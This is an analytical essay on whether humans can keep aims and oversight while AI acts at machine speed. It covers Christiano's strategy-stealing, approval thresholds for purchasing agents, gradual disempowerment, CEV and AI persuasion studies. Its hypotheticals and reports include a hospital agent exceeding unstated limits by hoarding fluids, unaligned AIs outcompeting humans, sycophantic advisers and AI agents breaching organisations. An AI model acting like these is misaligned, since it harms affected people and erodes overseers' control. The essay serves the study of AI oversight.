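The lack of feedback is harder to deal with. A reader of *For A Deep Reflection* comments that any step in an argument may be wrong, so the longer people reason without checking against experience, the more likely they are to make a disastrous mistake. If each step is 95% reliable, a 20-step argument has only a 36% chance of being sound. MacAskill's variety of societies would supply some experience, because people could live under different values and move if they disliked the result. But migration can be misleading evidence. The same reader imagines a pleasant society whose members have no children and which depends on immigrants from a slightly less happy one. It would attract people, though it could not survive alone. MacAskill also considers limiting how populous a country may become,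 to stop any one culture from dominating. Such limits could prevent people from moving to the places they like best.

People might also reflect well and still disagree. Ord accepts this, especially if ethics turns out to depend on what people happen to like, and says they should then look for the best achievable compromise. Some disagreements make compromise difficult. According to totalism, a theory in population ethics, the value of a population is its total welfare. Critical-level theories count only welfare above some threshold, and subtract for everyone who falls below it. A galaxy filled with barely happy people could be wonderful under totalism but terrible under a critical-level theory. Supporters of the two views could divide the galaxies between them, but that works only if neither side sees the other's use of its share as an atrocity.

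MacAskill takes the problem seriously in his later essay series, Forethought's *Better Futures*, which includes an argument against expecting people to converge. It also considers trade between people with different aims, though threats could spoil this. Brobin (2026), in *Summary of William MacAskill’s “Better Futures”*, reports that the series also describes the best possible future as a very narrow target. If so, both chances in the example are far too high. That alone doesn't undermine the case for waiting, which depends on the ratio between the two chances. If reflection raised the chance of hitting the target from 1% to 5%, it would be worthwhile unless the delay destroyed more than 80% of the value.

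But nobody could measure those chances, and agreement at the end of the reflection would not prove that people had got it right. They might agree because dissent had become risky, or because their circumstances had shaped their thinking. A reader of *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* points out that many committed altruists form their values in response to urgent suffering. In a world that had dealt with its emergencies, people might come to care about different things, and it is unclear whether those values would be better.

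MacAskill imagines billions of people taking part in the debate, but someone would still have to set the agenda and declare the question settled. Ord concedes that political debate today is far too poor for the purpose. He wants conclusions that people would still accept in a thousand years, rather than a truce that reflects who holds power now, but he has no detailed procedure for reaching them. MacAskill would discourage lying and brainwashing, especially by people in power. The critic who warns of stagnation answers that social pressure can keep people from pursuing a thought even when nobody lies.

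Leaving the long reflection to philosophers would be open to Leo XIV's objection that a few people should not choose values for everyone else. Opening it to every citizen would not be enough either. In a slave-owning society, a debate among citizens would have excluded the enslaved, who knew most about what was wrong with it. A debate among citizens today would leave out animals and people not yet born, unless someone spoke for them. The participants would then have to decide how much the interests of these groups count before they had finished reflecting on that question.

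## The case for slow human aims and fast machine action

Some writers would split the work between people and machines rather than make the world wait while people think. People would take as long as they need to settle aims and limits, and machines would act within them as fast as they can. A hospital committee, for example, might spend three months deciding what it wants from an AI agent that buys supplies. The agent would then place thousands of orders without asking anyone.

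Arthur Samuel stated the premise behind this division in his 1960 reply to Wiener. In a passage reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he denies that a machine has a will and says that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", apart from an occasional malfunction. The machine's apparent intentions, he argues, are either the programmer's own, specified in advance, or subsidiary ones that follow from those by rules the programmer specified. But this establishes only where the aims come from, and Wiener's bottle factory ruined its owner even though it did exactly what he had specified.

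Samuel's checkers program, which learned to beat him, had already cast doubt on the premise. In his 1959 paper, Samuel wrote that he gave the program the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete, partly redundant list of features of the game that might matter. He did not specify how much each feature should count, or even whether it was good or bad for the player.

Samuel could answer that the program's weights were subsidiary intentions, since he had written the procedure that found them. This is a fair answer for checkers, because the aim of winning was his. It is harder to give for today's language models. Their developers choose the data and a training method that rewards some outputs over others, and a model's aims, so far as it has any, come from that training rather than from written instructions. When a hospital tells such an agent to buy cheaply and never let a ward run out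 of supplies, the agent's interpretation of that instruction comes from its training. People supplied everything that went into the model, but nobody considered all of it beforehand, so developers have to achieve human control over its aims and test for it.

Samuel had not changed his mind when he commented on an older paper of Wiener's and accused Wiener's followers of "flaying the computer for man's failings" (Samuel, 1981). That is a reasonable complaint about blame, but it gives no reason to think people will foresee their failings in time.

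### Letting machines compete while people think

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano worked out the most ambitious version of this division. *Decoupling deliberation from competition* (Christiano, 2021) defines deliberation as thinking about what we want, learning about the world, talking to one another and resolving disagreements. Competition covers making money, racing to build infrastructure, running political campaigns and fighting wars. The two currently affect each other. Ten years of fighting for market share changes a person, so postponing deliberation until afterwards changes its result. Christiano fears that AI will make competition faster and more complex, and that people will adopt whichever AI is available first and whichever beliefs spread best.

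Everyone could stop competing until they had finished thinking, as in a strict long reflection. Christiano thinks this would be hard to achieve, because it would mean halting wars and any economic development that might give someone an advantage later. He would rather let competition continue and prevent it from affecting what people conclude.

Suppose Alice and Bob are rivals, and each has an AI that reliably does what its owner wants. The AIs earn money, fight if they have to, and keep their owners safe, including from the effects of any fighting. Once the AIs do nearly all the work, Alice's help would add almost nothing, so she gives up very little by spending her time thinking. Her AI can start work before she settles her final aims, because money, energy and security are useful for almost any aim. When she has decided, she tells it how to use them.

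All this requires AI that does what its owner wants. If the most competitive systems have aims of their own, Alice must use one to keep up with Bob, and she then competes with her own AI as well. The future would then depend on which values are easiest to build into a profitable machine.

Christiano does not expect even reliable AI to separate deliberation from competition completely, mainly because of persuasion. Talking to Bob helps Alice find out what she thinks, but it also gives Bob a chance to manipulate her. If each fears manipulation, each has a reason to become smarter faster, and competition again affects how they deliberate. They could deliberate apart for a while, but they would learn nothing from each other, and either might come back hostile. They could also agree to ban some kinds of manipulation, preferably before they grow suspicious. Any such ban would hurt people who can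 afford a lot of advertising, so they would have a motive to advertise while they still can.

Alice and Bob might also talk too slowly. While neither knows who will come out ahead, both would promise to treat the other with respect. If competition continues quickly while they talk, one may become far more powerful before they have agreed on anything, and the winner no longer needs the promise. Christiano suggests a minimal early agreement, such as not looking at the result until they have settled terms. He admits he has no real answer to this problem, but he worries about it less than about persuasion.

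Christiano's plan also faces the same objection as the long reflection, that people reason worse without competition to correct them, and he takes it seriously. Under full decoupling, a community that keeps making factual errors would keep its resources and might spend them on something that nobody likes. In the comments on Christiano's post, the computer engineer Wei Dai is more pessimistic than Christiano and expects bad deliberation to destroy more than half of the future's potential value. Christiano guesses that about 10% will be lost to mistakes that the wisest people alive could avoid and another 10% to harder ones. Neither estimate is based on measurement, but even a 20% loss is large for a plan meant to protect deliberation.

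Christiano makes another concession in the comments that weakens the plan more. He had imagined people deliberating for ten years or more, perhaps for a generation, but he accepts that this may not be realistic. His best guess, which he does not think very likely, is that agreements "reached at high speed" would protect those who want to take their time. But an agreement about who keeps what is one of the most serious decisions people could make, and they would have to make it quickly or leave it to their machines.

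### What strategy-stealing needs

While Alice thinks, her AI has to keep up with rivals that don't wait for human decisions. Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) gives a condition under which it could. The condition is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that would gain the group a similar amount of flexible influence, meaning influence it can later use for whatever it decides. The name comes from a game theory argument that in some games the second player cannot have a winning strategy, because the first player could make a harmless move and then use that strategy.

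If people hold 99% of the world's resources and an unaligned AI holds 1%, people can split theirs into 99 portions and manage each one as the AI manages its own. On average they would keep their 99%. Christiano presents this as an assumption for an argument about AI safety, and he lists ways it could fail.

Consulting people takes time, for a start. Let *s* be the share of resources that people hold at the outset, and *δ* the amount by which consultation lowers the growth rate of their share of the economy, compared with rivals who consult nobody. If both sides grow exponentially, people lose their majority after

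$$t = \frac{1}{\delta}\ln\left(\frac{s}{1-s}\right)$$

years. Starting from 99%, a handicap of two percentage points a year gives them about 230 years, and ten points gives them 46. In an economy that AI has made so fast that the handicap is 50 points, they have nine years, less than the decade Christiano hoped for. The assumption therefore works best if AIs need to consult their owners rarely.

But an AI that rarely consults its owner must interpret broad instructions. Dai objects that an AI which respects its owner's short-term wishes will also respect the owner's mistakes, and so lose ground to AIs that have no such owner. Christiano replies that he means wishes more like "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want", with the owner staying in control, and not wishes like starting a car company because someone heard they were profitable. Dai points out that Christiano's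 earlier examples were much narrower, such as arranging an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. An AI can follow such narrow instructions safely but won't win a competition that way, while a broad instruction that might let it win also leaves it to decide many things that the owner might have wanted to think about. Christiano answers that the AI should serve the preferences its owner would have on reflection, which it then has to predict.

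An unaligned AI could adopt a strategy that poisons the air, which people could not copy because they need to breathe. Owners may also be careless with their resources, and Christiano worries that some will hand them to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time.

Finally, people need AI as capable as their rivals'. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, AI agents traded second-hand goods for the company's employees for a week. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*, each of the 69 participants had $100 to spend and explained in a short interview what they wanted, and the agents then did all the bargaining. VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment* reports that people with the stronger model earned $2.68 more per item when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. The deals averaged about $22, so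 the advantage was around 12%. People with the weaker model did not clearly notice that they were doing worse. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), which modelled consumer markets with agents bargaining on both sides, also warns that users with less capable agents would systematically lose out. These sums are small, but Alice could not correct a disadvantage she never noticed, however long she thought about her aims.

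### How developers build the division today

Companies already use a modest form of this division when they give an agent a budget and a list of prohibited actions. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of AI safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors from companies, governments and universities, has a companion report on managing AI agents. Because people cannot approve every action in a long chain, Principle 10 of that report says they should make decisions at predefined points, based on how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. If an agent proves reliable, its operator can relax the requirements. Singapore's own guidance for companies lists four triggers for approval: high stakes, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and user-set boundaries.

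For the hospital's purchasing agent, the rules might look like this:

| Action | Rule |
|---|---|
| Compare prices, request quotes, draft orders | No approval needed |
| Place an order it can cancel within a week, inside a monthly budget | No approval needed, but the agent keeps a record |
| Place an order it cannot cancel, or sign a contract for more than a year | Wait for the purchasing manager |
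| Buy a medicine or device that doctors have not approved | Forbidden |

The committee sets the rules at human pace, and the agent does most of the buying at machine speed. The rules work only if the manager reviews contracts properly, and any system of approvals has the same difficulty.

Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's CSET, a research centre on security and technology, would divide the work more finely. She operated Tomahawk missiles and the AEGIS missile-defence system in the US military at 26. Speaking to an assembly of Nobel laureates in 2026, she argued that "machine speed" can be a misnomer, because a military decision has many parts and AI may speed up only some of them. She therefore wants critics to specify which part worries them. Her example is a soldier who must judge whether an attack is lawful. She finds an AI that just answers yes or no "highly problematic", but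 an AI could help the soldier find relevant evidence faster without leaving less time to consider it.

Suppose such a review takes an hour, with 50 minutes to gather evidence and ten to weigh it. If AI gathers the evidence in five minutes, the commander can give the soldier the other 45 to think, or he can demand four reviews an hour, each with the same ten minutes to weigh the evidence. Probasco stresses that militaries will have to choose what to do with the time they save. Ten minutes may also be too short if the AI finds three times as much evidence. The hospital faces the same choice on a smaller scale. Its agent can collect quotes and delivery records in minutes, and the manager can still take a week over a three-year contract, unless the hospital decides that one manager can now handle five times as many contracts.

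### Aims that nobody can state in full

The committee tells the agent to spend less on gloves while meeting the safety standard. The agent finds a cheaper glove that meets the standard but tears more often, so nurses start wearing two pairs. This is easy to fix. Someone complains, the committee adds a rule about tearing, and the agent switches suppliers.

During a shortage of intravenous fluid, the same agent orders three months' stock because the committee told it never to run out. A nearby children's hospital then has none. The order was within budget and the agent could have cancelled it, so it needed no approval. Nobody on the committee would have agreed to the order, but they hadn't thought to forbid it. Another three months of discussion might not have helped, because people often discover what they want only when they see what a particular decision does. To that extent, they cannot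 finish setting their aims before the agent starts acting.

Speed makes such omissions more harmful. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) points out that AI agents can bargain with suppliers whom firms could not afford to deal with one by one, so both gains and systematic errors spread across many transactions. A human buyer who misunderstood the policy on fluids might place one bad order before a colleague objected, while an agent could place 50 that same morning.

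The hospital could tell the agent to ask whenever the rules do not settle a case. If the agent places 2,000 orders a week and 1% of them raise a question, the manager has a manageable 20 questions to answer. But to know when to ask, the agent has to recognise that the committee never considered the children's hospital, and that takes much of the judgement that the division was supposed to leave to people. If the agent instead predicts what the committee would want on reflection, as Christiano proposes, it may well be right, but it would be filling in part of the aim itself, at machine speed, and the committee would find out afterwards.

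### Options the machine has already chosen

A hospital's contract for surgical supplies is about to expire, and its AI agent must wait for approval to sign a new one because it will last three years. The agent compares 40 suppliers and sends the manager the best three. She spends a week on them, rings other hospitals and picks one. She deliberates properly, but only about three options. One of the other 37 suppliers charges 4% more but has a warehouse in the same city, which would keep the operating theatres running if the port closed. She never hears about that supplier because the agent ranked them by price.

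Probasco's distinction between gathering evidence and weighing it has a weakness, because whoever gathers the evidence decides what there is to weigh. She recognises this danger, and thinks that a single AI in a group of officers planning an attack could dangerously skew the discussion because it commands the data and seems objective. She would instead use ten or more models, each generating plausible scenarios that make the officers confront their assumptions.

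The manager could do something similar by asking several agents for rival shortlists, one by price, one by reliability and one by distance. That would probably have turned up the local warehouse. But it would take more of her time, and models with similar training may all leave out the same thing. It would be quicker to write down what matters before the agent searches, and to ask for a few of the suppliers it rejected, with the reasons. None of this slows the search, but she has to spend some of the time it saves on checking how the agent chose.

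### Reversible steps that add up

Suppose three hospitals of equal size buy everything from one local distributor, which would have to close if it lost 30% of its sales. Each hospital has its own agent, which finds a slightly cheaper national supplier and moves 2% of the hospital's orders there every month. The hospitals require an agent to get approval before moving more than 25% of its orders away from any supplier within a year. Each agent moves only 24% in 12 months, so none has to ask. By the fifteenth month the distributor has lost 30% of its sales and closes.

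The agents could have cancelled any of those orders, but cancelling them now will not reopen the warehouse. If only one hospital had used such an agent, the distributor would have lasted nearly four years at that rate. Requiring each step to be reversible cannot prevent this, and a limit on one hospital's total prevents it only if the other two hospitals make no changes of their own.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that something like this could happen to whole societies. Companies might let AI choose their suppliers, governments might let it handle their administration, and the public might let it make much of their culture, each for sensible local reasons. People would lose direct means of control, such as votes and consumer choice. They would also lose the less obvious protection of being needed as workers, which is part of why economies and states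 have had to serve them. Losses in one area would make losses in the others more likely, until people could no longer recover their influence. According to Wiblin's 2025 interview with David Duvenaud, a co-author, this could happen even if every AI did exactly what it was told.

As a partial remedy, Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that would represent people faithfully and keep up with the competition, as Alice's AI was supposed to. But in *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement*, Kulveit (2025) warns that companies and states would have delegates too. Today a clever person can sometimes outwit a corporation because the corporation also thinks with human brains, but with AI it could buy more thinking. Its delegates could also work together more easily than those of individuals, who want different things. Kulveit still wants people to have delegates,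 but he thinks they also need something like a state committed to empowering its citizens.

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses two other remedies: a basic level of service for everyone, and credentials that would let agents deal only with others of similar ability. It describes an easy solution as unlikely, but notes that agents could also weaken the power online platforms now have over their users. Neither remedy would have saved the distributor, since the three agents were equally capable and none was cheating anyone.

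The larger prediction is open to dispute. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that such scenarios assume that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose power. That is less plausible if the decaying institutions include ones that AI companies need, such as courts that enforce their contracts. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (Davidson, 2025) argues that if AI is aligned, people will still own capital after they stop earning wages, and AI can invest it for them. Davidson therefore thinks a few people are more likely to gain extreme power than everyone is to lose it, an outcome he guesses is about ten times less likely. He also thinks that refusing to hand decisions to aligned AI could be a grave mistake, since the AI could be more competent and less selfish than the people it replaced.

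If Davidson is right, it is less likely that nobody will be in charge. But the argument offers much less support for Christiano's plan, which was meant to give everyone time to think and then some influence over what happens. If a few owners end up with all the power, everyone else will have time to think but no influence.

Davidson adds that gradual problems leave time to respond as they appear. This is true if someone notices early enough, but none of the three hospitals would see anything wrong in its own records. A regional health authority that could see all their orders might notice the problem within a few months. It could then make the hospitals buy enough from the local distributor to keep it in business, and they would pay slightly more for their supplies.

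## The case for speeding up human reflection with AI

Christiano's plan gives Alice ten years or more to settle her aims while her AI competes on her behalf. If AI could help her do the same thinking in one year, she would need protection for a much shorter time. Some writers therefore want to shorten the time people take to understand a problem and decide what to do, so that more decisions fit inside the control window.

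How much time this saves depends on which parts of the work AI can speed up. Suppose a city takes 12 months to decide whether to close a school. Officials spend eight months collecting evidence, drafting options and summarising comments, and residents spend four months reading, arguing and changing their minds. If AI makes the officials' part ten times faster, the decision takes 4.8 months, so the whole process is only 2.5 times faster. In general, if AI makes a share *f* of the work *k* times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

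$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/k}$$

which computer scientists know as Amdahl's law. Even if the officials' part took no time at all, the city would still need four months. To do better than that, AI would have to help the residents think faster, or do some of their thinking for them.

### Helping a group find common ground

The best-known attempt to speed up group discussion is the Habermas Machine, a language model that acts as a mediator. It is named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that people should reach agreement through argument, not pressure. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of the model on small groups in the UK. Each member wrote an opinion on a divisive question, such as Brexit, immigration or the minimum wage. The model drafted a statement that the whole group might endorse, the members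 criticised it, and the model revised it. The researchers had trained the model over several rounds on people's ratings to win as much group approval as possible.

In experiments with 5,734 people, Tessler and colleagues found that participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups were less divided afterwards, but people who had only shared their opinions with one another were not. The model's statements also featured dissenting views prominently. However, participants chose the model's statement only 56% of the time, and the human mediators were randomly chosen participants, so the study doesn't show that the model would outperform a professional mediator.

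A bigger concern is that the researchers trained the model to write statements people approve of, and a statement can win approval because it resolves a disagreement or because it is too vague to offend anyone. Parents who want to keep the school and taxpayers who want to close it could all endorse a statement that the city should "put children first while spending responsibly" and be no closer to a decision. Letting members criticise each draft helps, since someone can object that it is too vague. But if they all like a vague statement, it still meets the training target.

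Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* accepts the results but argues that AI should support the human relationships on which democratic participation depends. Those relationships come partly from listening, which is slow. In *On Becoming Human*, Zubizarreta-Ada (2025) describes how a human facilitator repeats what someone has said and asks whether they have understood it correctly. If the Habermas Machine does this for everyone, the parents and the taxpayers may never have to understand each other, even though they will still be neighbours when the school closes. A city could avoid this by letting AI write the drafts and using the time saved for meetings. It is an open question whether that works better. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* notes that people have speculated a lot about such tools but tested them relatively little.

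### Advisers on hard questions

MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse would also use AI to advise people on the largest political and ethical questions. In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), they consider a period in which AI takes over AI research and technology advances extremely fast. One response is to make sure superintelligence is aligned and leave every other problem to it. They agree that this makes sense for some problems, such as those nanotechnology may cause, but argue that others will arrive before superintelligence can handle them. Treaties take years to negotiate, and someone who has already used AI to seize a country will not give it up when a wiser system arrives.

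They therefore want people to start building AI forecasters, policy advisers, tutors for politicians and programs that check claims during a debate. Making these tools available won't be enough. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that British and American civil servants working on sensitive matters cannot easily use the best public models, and that governments already choose human advisers partly for their loyalty. They also want to gain time for reflection where possible, for example through a temporary international agreement not to send settlement probes beyond the Solar System.

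An AI adviser's character matters as much as its intelligence. If a minister has three weeks to decide whether parents may edit their embryos' genes, a sycophantic adviser would find arguments for whatever she already believes, leaving her more confident but no wiser. A more disagreeable adviser could use that time to tell her which of her reasons contradict each other. Forethought suggests that developers settle such traits early, in the documents that specify how a model should behave.

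Goldhaber, in *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, is more hopeful still, and predicts that listening to AI advisers could avert a catastrophe. But a speaker on the website of 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization, expects people to go beyond listening and hand over more and more of their decisions as they come to trust these systems. The speaker expects that many people won't have strong views and will be happy to be guided one way or another.

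If everyone trusts the same adviser, the group may decide worse even though each person decides better. Suppose 101 councillors vote on a question that has a right answer, and each independently has a 60% chance of getting it right. The majority will be right about 98% of the time, because individual mistakes tend to cancel out. Now suppose they all follow one AI that is right 80% of the time. Each councillor is right more often than before, but the council's accuracy falls to 80%. Real councillors read the same newspapers and talk to one another, so they have less independence to lose. They could keep some of it by using different advisers, or by writing down their own views before asking for advice.

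### Predicting what people would conclude

In the most ambitious proposals, a machine would work out what people would want after far more thought than they have time for. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2004) gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A when the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls what Fred would choose if he knew better his "volition", and proposes that a superintelligent AI should act on the volition of humankind as a whole.

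Take Ana, who buys the cheapest chicken in the shop. The AI would start from a model of her mind and predict how her wishes would change under four conditions:

1. She knows more, including how the chickens live.
2. She thinks faster, so she can get through years of argument about whether that matters.
3. She is more like the person she wishes she were. Perhaps she would rather not let habit decide what she eats.
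4. She has "grown up farther together" with other people, so that they have influenced each other along the way.

The AI would do the same for everyone else and look for wishes on which people agree. But Yudkowsky suggests that a strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%, so Ana's chickens might be safe even if most people would still mildly prefer cheap meat.

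Yudkowsky names three things that should make the AI cautious. *Spread* is how unpredictable the result is, *muddle* is how much a person's wishes contradict one another, and *distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. All three should count more heavily against telling people to do something than against warning them off it. If people's distant future selves would value cheesecake for reasons nobody can understand today, the AI should stop people from destroying cheesecakes but not make them fill their lives with cheesecake. If the whole prediction is too chaotic, the AI should call a programmer or shut down.

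Yudkowsky proposed this because he did not trust programmers, himself included, to write down the right moral principles. He recalls how recently black Americans had to sit at the back of the bus, and asks what people in the future will find equally shocking about the present. He meant the extrapolation only as a starting point, which people's predicted wishes could replace with something better. Within two days he doubted his own rules for weighing agreement, because a rule that demands compromise is hard to remove by compromise. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* reserves the idea for an extremely advanced AI whose builders are extremely confident that they can align it with a complicated goal.

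Yudkowsky left open how the AI would do the extrapolating. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to specify a goal of this kind exactly. (Indirect normativity is Bostrom's term for giving an AI a way of finding the right goal instead of the goal itself.) Christiano's definition has three parts. *H* is a mathematical description of one person's brain, and *T* is an imaginary computer with unlimited power that this person can use. The simulated person can think for as long as they like, and can create a pleasant place to live and simulate other people to work with. In the end they output a number, *U*:

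$$U = \text{Output}(H, T)$$

The AI's goal is to maximize *U*. The person could, for example, specify a calculation that gives a high number if the real world goes well and a low number if it goes badly.

The proposal does not require anyone to run the simulation. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) compares *U* to the number of primes below $2^{2^{100}}$, which is easy to define but hard to compute exactly. Mathematicians can still estimate that number, and Christiano hopes that an AI could reason about *U* in a similar way. Long before it knew anything else about the person's final values, it might conclude that they would object to torture. In *Formalizing value extrapolation*, his short introduction to the idea, Christiano explains that when catastrophe threatens, it makes sense to leave the philosophy to someone "on a more relaxed schedule". Here that person is imaginary,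 so their centuries of thought take no real time.

Christiano did not think anyone should run an AI with this goal, but its precision makes it easier to criticise. In the discussion below his introduction, a reader points out that an exact definition may be useless to the AI that has to follow it. Suppose the definition contained only a cryptographic hash of the brain data, a short code from which nobody can feasibly recover the original. With unlimited computing power, one could search for the data that match the code, so *U* would be the same number as before. But a real AI that had only the definition could not even work out that *U* counts against torture. Christiano suggests that the AI could learn from people's understanding of one another, or ask them. The reader doubts that it could do so without first having a usable model of a human.

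Other readers worry that the simulated person might go mad, procrastinate forever or come to care more about simulated people than real ones. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* objects that the design hides moral choices inside technical ones. Hunger makes people less charitable, which is a reason to leave it out of the simulation, but people who have never been hungry may find it harder to sympathise with those who are. A programmer has to decide whether to simulate hunger, whose brain to use and how long to let it think.

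### Whether the verdict binds anyone

Suppose an AI computes for an hour and correctly predicts that nearly everyone would ban chicken farming if they thought about it for 1,000 years. Whether people today have a reason to ban it depends on what makes a moral conclusion correct.

Moral realists believe there are moral facts to discover. *The despair of normative realism bot* describes a version of realism in which these facts are over and above anything science could find in the natural world. If such facts exist, the speed of the method used to find them doesn't matter, just as a sum can be correct whether a clerk or a calculator does it. The AI's report is then evidence about chicken farming, and its strength depends on how reliably long thought leads people to the moral facts. But nobody can check that reliability against a list of known answers, and people who think for 1,000 years could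 become very good at defending a mistake.

On a second view, there are no such independent facts, and something is good for Ana if an idealised version of her would endorse it. The report then matters even more, because her idealised self's endorsement is what makes the ban right. Speed again makes no difference as long as the prediction is accurate.

But Ana has many possible idealised selves. One reads a farmer's memoir first and comes to love the farming life, while another starts with a report from a slaughterhouse and is disgusted. Each eventually reads everything the other has read, but they may still disagree, because their first impressions affected how they took in the rest. More facts won't settle which of them has authority. Ana could choose the procedure herself, but she may be undecided about that too, or choose badly. If her idealised self chooses it, someone must first decide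 how to idealise her. The resulting self's approval of the procedure doesn't show that the procedure was a good one, since a successfully brainwashed person would also approve of the brainwashing.

Defenders can reply that Ana doesn't need a unique answer. If almost all of her plausible idealised selves reject torture, she can safely reject it too, and treat the questions they disagree on as open. This makes the view much more workable, but it limits what an AI can settle for her. Her idealised selves may well disagree about the very questions people wanted the machine to answer, such as what to do with the galaxy.

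On the third view, a conclusion about what to value has authority over Ana only once she has reached it or chosen to accept it. Similarly, even if a program predicts with perfect accuracy that a couple will agree to marry, they are not married until they do so. The AI's report is, on this view, advice from people who do not exist, and Ana may accept or reject it. She might reject it, for example, because she finds that her idealised self has become cruel.

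This seems right about decisions that are partly about who someone wants to be. It is less convincing when other people or animals suffer in the meantime. The chickens suffer in the same way whether or not Ana has made up her mind, and a slave-owner could not have justified keeping his slaves by saying that he needed to conclude for himself that slavery was wrong. The view also allows faster decisions than it first appears to, because people can choose to defer. A country could vote to follow an AI's verdict on some question for five years, as a patient may let a surgeon decide what to do during an operation. But people would have to make that choice themselves and be able to reverse it.

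Supporters of all three views could accept something like Yudkowsky's caution. Using fast reflection to delay an irreversible step is safer than using it to justify one. If an AI predicts that people will bitterly regret the step, they have a good reason to wait, and waiting usually leaves the choice open. But if they act on a prediction that they will be glad of it, they lose any chance to find out that the prediction was wrong.

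### If technology speeds up more than philosophy

Dai (2019) argues in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* that a good long-term future depends on getting many hard philosophical questions right. He worries that AI will accelerate science and engineering more than philosophy, so that people gain new powers before they are ready to use them well.

Suppose that, without AI, engineers would take 50 years to develop a drug that permanently changes people's values, and philosophers and the public would take 40 years to work out when anyone should use it. The answer would come ten years before the drug. If AI makes the engineering ten times faster and the moral debate three times faster, the drug arrives after five years and the answer after about 13, so people are worse prepared for the drug even though they reach the answer sooner.

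Such a gap is plausible because proofs are easier to check than philosophical arguments. Lean, for example, checked every line of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Anthropic's agents wrote. Developers can therefore reward a model for correct proofs, but they have no program that can check whether an argument about the value of future generations is sound. They can ask people whether they find the argument convincing, but that trains a model to convince people. Dai therefore asks whether people first need to solve metaphilosophy, or understand what makes philosophical reasoning good. In Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, he and Moorhouse discuss whether the wisdom of leading AIs will inevitably lag behind their skill at coding, maths and science.

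Part of philosophy can be checked, however. An AI could prove that five attractive principles about population can't all be true, which might save philosophers decades of trying to reconcile them. They would still have to decide for themselves which principle to give up. MacAskill and Moorhouse would also answer that the gap is partly a choice, since companies and governments can pay for tools that improve reasoning and delay the technologies that most require good reasoning. In the example, delaying the drug by nine years would be enough.

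Persuasion is the more immediate danger, because an AI that convinces people can look as if it has helped them reflect. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in the UK. Training the models to persuade made them up to 51% more persuasive. They persuaded people largely by giving them a lot of information, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. Many participants may have felt that they were changing their minds because of the evidence, when some of it was false.

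The gain in persuasiveness came from how the researchers trained and instructed the models. Developers could reward accuracy instead, so these results do not show that AI can only mislead. Users also need a better test than whether people agree at the end. The city with the threatened school could ask residents to explain the case against their new view, show them the best reply to whatever the AI told them, and see how many still hold that view a month later. The extra month would bring the decision to 5.8 months, still less than half the original 12.

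## The case for machine-speed decisions, and the pressure of competition

Some decisions can't wait for human review. A city can spend an extra month deciding whether to close a school, but an implanted defibrillator has to detect a lethal heart rhythm and give a shock within seconds. If a cardiologist had to approve the shock first, the patient might die before anyone had read the trace. Competition plays no part in this need for speed.

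People also defend machine speed by saying that their rivals will use it. Suppose two companies would both like an engineer to read all AI-written code before they release it. If each expects to lose customers because of the delay, both may stop doing this, even though neither thinks it makes its product better. Both companies would benefit from an agreement to slow down. Such an agreement would only do harm in the case of defibrillators, because patients would die waiting for the shock.

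Writers on defence often treat these arguments as one. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, observes that AI can shorten every step of a military decision except the human one. Human review can therefore be "both a safeguard and a structural disadvantage" when the enemy does without it. Depending on the decision, such an enemy may make waiting harmful in itself or only uncompetitive.

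### When waiting does the damage

In missile defence, the attacker sets the deadline. A missile skimming the sea at 300 metres a second might come over a ship's radar horizon 27 km away and hit the ship 90 seconds later. Suppose the ship must fire within 60 seconds and an officer needs 40 to check what the object is. She can deal with one missile, but if eight arrive together, she will still be checking the second when time runs out. More officers would help against the eight, but not against one missile three times as fast, which would hit in 30 seconds, before anyone could finish checking it.

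Defenders of human pace could accept a commander authorising automatic fire against missiles in advance, but the system may misidentify its target. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the computer of a US Patriot battery classified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radar missile, and the crew shot it down, killing both airmen. People in a hurry can also misread good data. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board, because they believed it was descending towards them, although the ship's AEGIS system had tracked it climbing.

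People made the final decision in both cases, and it didn't help. A navy could instead let its ships fire automatically only at objects flying faster than any airliner, and give officers more time to identify the rest. This would protect passengers at some extra risk to the crew, a trade-off the navy can weigh months before any attack.

Cyber defence has similar deadlines. Help Net Security's *AI agents exploited PaperCut flaws to breach 395 organizations* (2026) describes an attacker who used AI agents for most of the work of breaking into print management software. According to GreyNoise, the security firm that investigated, the agents got into 11 organisations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour. At one American high school, they needed seven minutes after first getting in to reach an administrator account that controlled the network. They reached such an account at only 12 organisations,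 taking from five minutes to nearly two and a half hours.

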